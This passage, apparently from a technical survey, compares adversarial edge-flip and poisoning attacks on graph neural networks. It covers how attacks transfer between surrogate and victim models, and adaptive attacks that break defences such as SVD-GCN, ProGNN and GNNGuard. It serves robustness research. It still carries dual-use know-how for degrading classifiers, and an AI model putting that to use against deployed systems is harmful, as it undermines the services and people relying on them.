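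Ngo and colleagues found similar results with local attacks on homophilic graphs, where GraphSAGE was the most resistant undefended victim. They also tested PNA, which combines several ways of summarising neighbours. With one flip on Citeseer and PubMed, the random baseline, which uses no surrogate, caused PNA to misclassify more targets than any other attack did.

But an attack doesn't always work best on the victim most similar to its surrogate. SGA's surrogate is a simplified GCN, yet on the large arXiv citation graph, five edge flips after training made GraphSAGE misclassify 71.3% of targets and a GCN 58.7%. PR-BCD, whose surrogate is an ordinary GCN, was more effective against the GCN (39.3%) than against GraphSAGE (28.0%). These figures come from a single data split.

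Some objectives may transfer well because they depend mainly on the graph. In the eigenvector-based feature attack of *A Separation Principle*, for example, the model's weights determine only which features to change. The paper predicts good transfer when different architectures learn similar leading weights. In its tests on graphs with continuous features, three attacks came within six percentage points of perfect transfer. The paper reports no comparable result for edge changes.

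### Graph transformers

Graph transformers let every node attend to every other node and learn about the edges through extra inputs, such as the number of steps between two nodes. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch et al., 2024) points out that PGD and PR-BCD can't attack these models directly. Both attacks need gradients for fractional edges, but a step count is defined only when each edge is either present or absent.

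One solution is to attack a relaxed version of the transformer that gives the same predictions on ordinary graphs, changes continuously between them and doesn't take much more computation. Graphormer, for example, has a learned vector for each node degree. For a fractional degree of 2.3, the relaxed model adds 70% of the vector for degree 2 to 30% of the vector for degree 3. To compute path lengths, it sets each edge's length to one divided by its weight. A candidate edge with a weight of 0.1 counts as ten steps long, so it hardly shortens any path.

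Foth and colleagues found several graph transformers very fragile once the attacker had usable gradients. They kept the tanh margin for node classification, so the obstacle there was the model rather than the loss. In graph classification, attacks that inject nodes could halve accuracy by changing 2% of the edges. These are white-box attacks on each transformer, so they don't measure how much a graph altered using a GCN surrogate would damage a transformer's accuracy.

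### No features

Node features give a model a second source of information, which edge flips can't change. The Polblogs dataset has no node features, so a common workaround is to give each node a unique one-hot feature vector. A labelled node can then influence another node in a single training step of the linear surrogate only if their two-step neighbourhoods overlap. In Cora, where the features record which words each paper contains, papers far apart in the graph can still influence each other through shared words.

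This should make the surrogate's training depend more on exactly how it passes information along edges, so an attack on that training should transfer less well. The Polblogs results are consistent with this. Metattack's effect falls from 18.4 points on a GCN to 8.5 on GraphSAGE, while the effect of PGD with cross-entropy, which barely affects the other three graphs, falls only from 11.5 to 9.5. So although Metattack beats both versions of PGD against a GCN, cross-entropy PGD is the strongest attack in the table against GraphSAGE, and Carlini-Wagner PGD is the strongest against a GAT.

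Metacon's advantage also disappears against a GAT on Polblogs, where accuracy is 82.1% after Metacon-D and 80.9% after Metattack. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so the reversal may be chance. Metacon-D did beat Metattack against a GCN on the same graph, so its contrastive loss can help even without node features, but the gain seems tied to the GCN surrogate.

Polblogs also has only two classes and far more links per node than the citation graphs, so missing features may not be the cause of the poor transfer. Repeating the transfer tests on Cora with its features removed would show whether they are. The cause is easier to identify for a loss that measures feature similarity, such as SRLIM's. When features are missing or random, the loss itself is the problem because it has no useful similarity to preserve.

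### A defended victim

Many defences delete or downweight suspicious edges before the model uses them. If the attacker doesn't know this, much of the budget may go to edges that never reach the victim model. Yoon and colleagues tried three defences at the same 5% budget. GCN-Jaccard removes edges between nodes whose features overlap too little. RGCN represents each node by a distribution and gives less weight to its most variable features. ProGNN learns a cleaned adjacency matrix during training, which is encouraged to be sparse and close to low-rank and to link similar nodes.

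| Attack | Jaccard, Cora | RGCN, Cora | ProGNN, Cora | Jaccard, Citeseer | RGCN, Citeseer | ProGNN, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 81.6% | 83.8% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| Metattack | 77.4% | 75.6% | 83.0% | 70.9% | 66.4% | 72.5% |
| GraD | 77.6% | 75.9% | 83.3% | 70.8% | 66.5% | 72.9% |
| Metacon-S | 77.8% | 75.5% | 82.8% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| Metacon-D | 77.2% | 74.2% | 83.1% | 70.7% | 66.3% | 73.1% |

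ProGNN's accuracy on Cora stays between 82.8% and 83.3% under all four attacks, compared with 83.8% on the clean graph. The choice of loss makes no visible difference against ProGNN because none of the attacks lowers its accuracy by more than one point. Against an undefended GCN, accuracy differs by up to 1.6 points between the same attacks.

Some of the clean figures appear to be copying errors. On Cora, the figures for RGCN and ProGNN exactly match those for GraphSAGE and GAT, including the standard deviations, and on Citeseer, RGCN's figure matches GAT's. Such an error would affect the size of the drops but not the comparison between attacks.

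*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) gives good reason to doubt both that ProGNN is robust and that these losses are poor. It surveys 49 defences, selects seven before running any experiments, and designs an adaptive attack for each, one that accounts for how the defence works. For comparison, it also attacks an ordinary GCN and transfers the altered graphs to the defences, which is how most papers test them.

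"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" summarises robustness as the area under the accuracy curve across attack budgets. For global attacks, it counts only the area above the accuracy of a model that ignores edges, since below that accuracy it would be better to discard the graph. Adaptive attacks reduced this measure by 40% on average compared with transferred attacks. Under global attack, almost half of the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN.

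SVD-GCN is the most extreme case. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which filters out most edges that Nettack adds. The gradient through this step is too unstable to use, so Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced it with

$$\mathrm{LRA}(A+\delta A) \approx \mathrm{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ii}+P_{jj}\right).$$

Here LRA is the low-rank approximation, $\delta A$ contains the flips, $\circ$ multiplies matching entries, and $P$ projects onto the eigenvectors that the defence keeps. The weight $W_{ij}$ estimates how much of a flip remains after the approximation. If $P_{ii}$ is 0.9 and $P_{jj}$ is 0.7, about 80% of the flip remains. The attack ended up connecting nodes of very high degree, and flipping 2% of the edges on Cora ML reduced accuracy to below 24%. SVD-GCN would have seemed partly robust if it had been tested only on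 the graphs altered for the other models.

Breaking ProGNN took more work, including simplifying its training procedure and using a starting point from an attack on a GCN. The attack succeeded on a graph with the same number of nodes (2,485) and edges (5,069) as the one Yoon and colleagues call Cora. The poor transfer in the table above is therefore mostly due to the surrogate, which has no cleaning step.

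Nettack became much stronger when it knew which edges the defence would filter out, but using the defended model's weights in place of its own surrogate's rarely made it stronger.

When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked each model directly, the tanh margin and the margin in probabilities were the strongest global losses in almost every case. Cross-entropy could beat the tanh margin when Geisler and colleagues transferred attacks from an ordinary GCN to a Soft Median model. Given the direct-attack results, this exception may be due more to the transfer than to the loss, though the two papers used somewhat different versions of the defence.

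A transfer test ranks combinations of a loss and a surrogate. This is the ranking that matters to an attacker who doesn't know the defence, but it can badly mislead someone who wants to know which loss is better or whether a defence works.

The benchmark results from Ngo and colleagues seem to conflict with this, since optimising PR-BCD directly against defended models made only a marginal difference. But they deliberately left out attacks designed to bypass each defence's mechanism. Access to a defended model doesn't help much when a hard filter blocks the gradient. GNNGuard, for instance, drops edges between dissimilar nodes, and Mujkanovic and colleagues had to rearrange that step to get gradients for the dropped edges.

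In the benchmark, GNNGuard deleted every edge in Chameleon, so it no longer used the graph. Every attack on it therefore had a success rate of exactly zero, regardless of the surrogate loss.

An attacker can also build an expected defence into the loss. In *Blackknife*, Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026) attack graphs with several types of nodes and edges. Their objective penalises new edges that would stand out by their features, and includes a classifier trained to recognise altered graphs. They report competitive success rates against five architectures and three defences without querying the victim model. The surrogate and the permitted edge changes also differ from those of earlier attacks, so it is hard to say how much the penalties contribute.

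### Moving between evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack is fitted to one set of weights. If the victim then retrains on the altered graph, it ends up with different weights, and some of the flips may no longer matter. Mujkanovic and colleagues saw an extreme version with ProGNN. Their PGD flips poisoned it only when it trained with the same random seed as the model they had attacked. They fixed most of this by training several models with different seeds and picking one at random for each PGD step. On average, the attacker then maximises

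$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(f_{\theta_k}(\tilde{A},X)\big),$$

where $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ are the weights of the $K$ models. The attack loss is unchanged, so the original problem was reliance on a single surrogate.

Transfer in the other direction is also poor. PGD on fixed weights was the best global method for evasion, and attacks that differentiate through training were unsuited to evasion. For poisoning, Metattack and Meta-PGD (PGD with meta-gradients) usually performed best. The optimiser used to train the surrogate also mattered. When Metattack trained the surrogate with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, the attack was weaker than reusing flips from an evasion attack.

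Poisoning results can also exaggerate how well flips transfer. Ngo and colleagues tested the same flips before retraining (evasion) and after it (poisoning). On Squirrel, one flip by FGA against RUNG, a defended model, succeeded on 1.9% of targets in evasion and 20.5% in poisoning. The random baseline rose from 2.1% to 11.3%. Retraining alone probably caused some of the increase, since the original model had classified every target correctly.

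### Comparing edge rankings before the attack

A tester can check for a proxy loss that favors the wrong flips before using any of the budget, by scoring the same candidate flips with the proxy loss and a classification loss on the same surrogate and comparing the top-ranked flips. Suppose there are six candidates and a budget of three. The second column estimates how much each flip would raise the classification loss, and the others give the order in which an attack would choose the flips under each of two proxy losses.

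| Flip | Rise in classification loss | Rank under proxy A | Rank under proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 1 | 4 |
| b | 0.80 | 2 | 3 |
| c | 0.75 | 5 | 2 |
| d | 0.70 | 6 | 1 |
| e | 0.10 | 4 | 5 |
| f | −0.40 | 3 | 6 |

Selecting flips by classification loss gives a, b and c. Each proxy gives two of those three, a 67% overlap. But proxy A also gives f, which helps the victim. If the effects add up, proxy A's flips raise the classification loss by 1.30, or 53% of the best possible 2.45. Proxy B replaces a with d, which is nearly as good, and reaches 92%. Adding up the classification scores of the selected flips is therefore more informative than counting shared edges.

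A low overlap isn't necessarily bad, and a high one should be compared with a baseline. Chance is a weak baseline, because two random sets of 253 flips (a 5% budget on Cora's largest component) would share only about 0.02 edges on average. A better baseline is the overlap between two runs that use the classification loss with different seeds. The classification loss should also be a good one, such as the tanh margin. For poisoning, both rankings need meta-gradients. An attacker without labels would have to use pseudo-labels, which weakens the check.

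The transfer experiments by Yoon and colleagues and by Mujkanovic and colleagues don't test whether agreement between edge rankings predicts damage to the victim model. Comparing the rankings is therefore a plausible diagnostic, but no evidence supports it yet. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proposes a transferability rate based on accuracy, but this measures transfer after the attack.

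The check can expose a misaligned loss, but it cannot detect that a victim behaves differently from the surrogate, because both rankings come from the surrogate. A good score on Polblogs would not have shown that Metacon's advantage would vanish against a GAT. One could test whether the check is worth running by computing it for several proxy losses on a range of graphs and measuring how well the scores predict the accuracy that GCN, GAT and defended victims lose.
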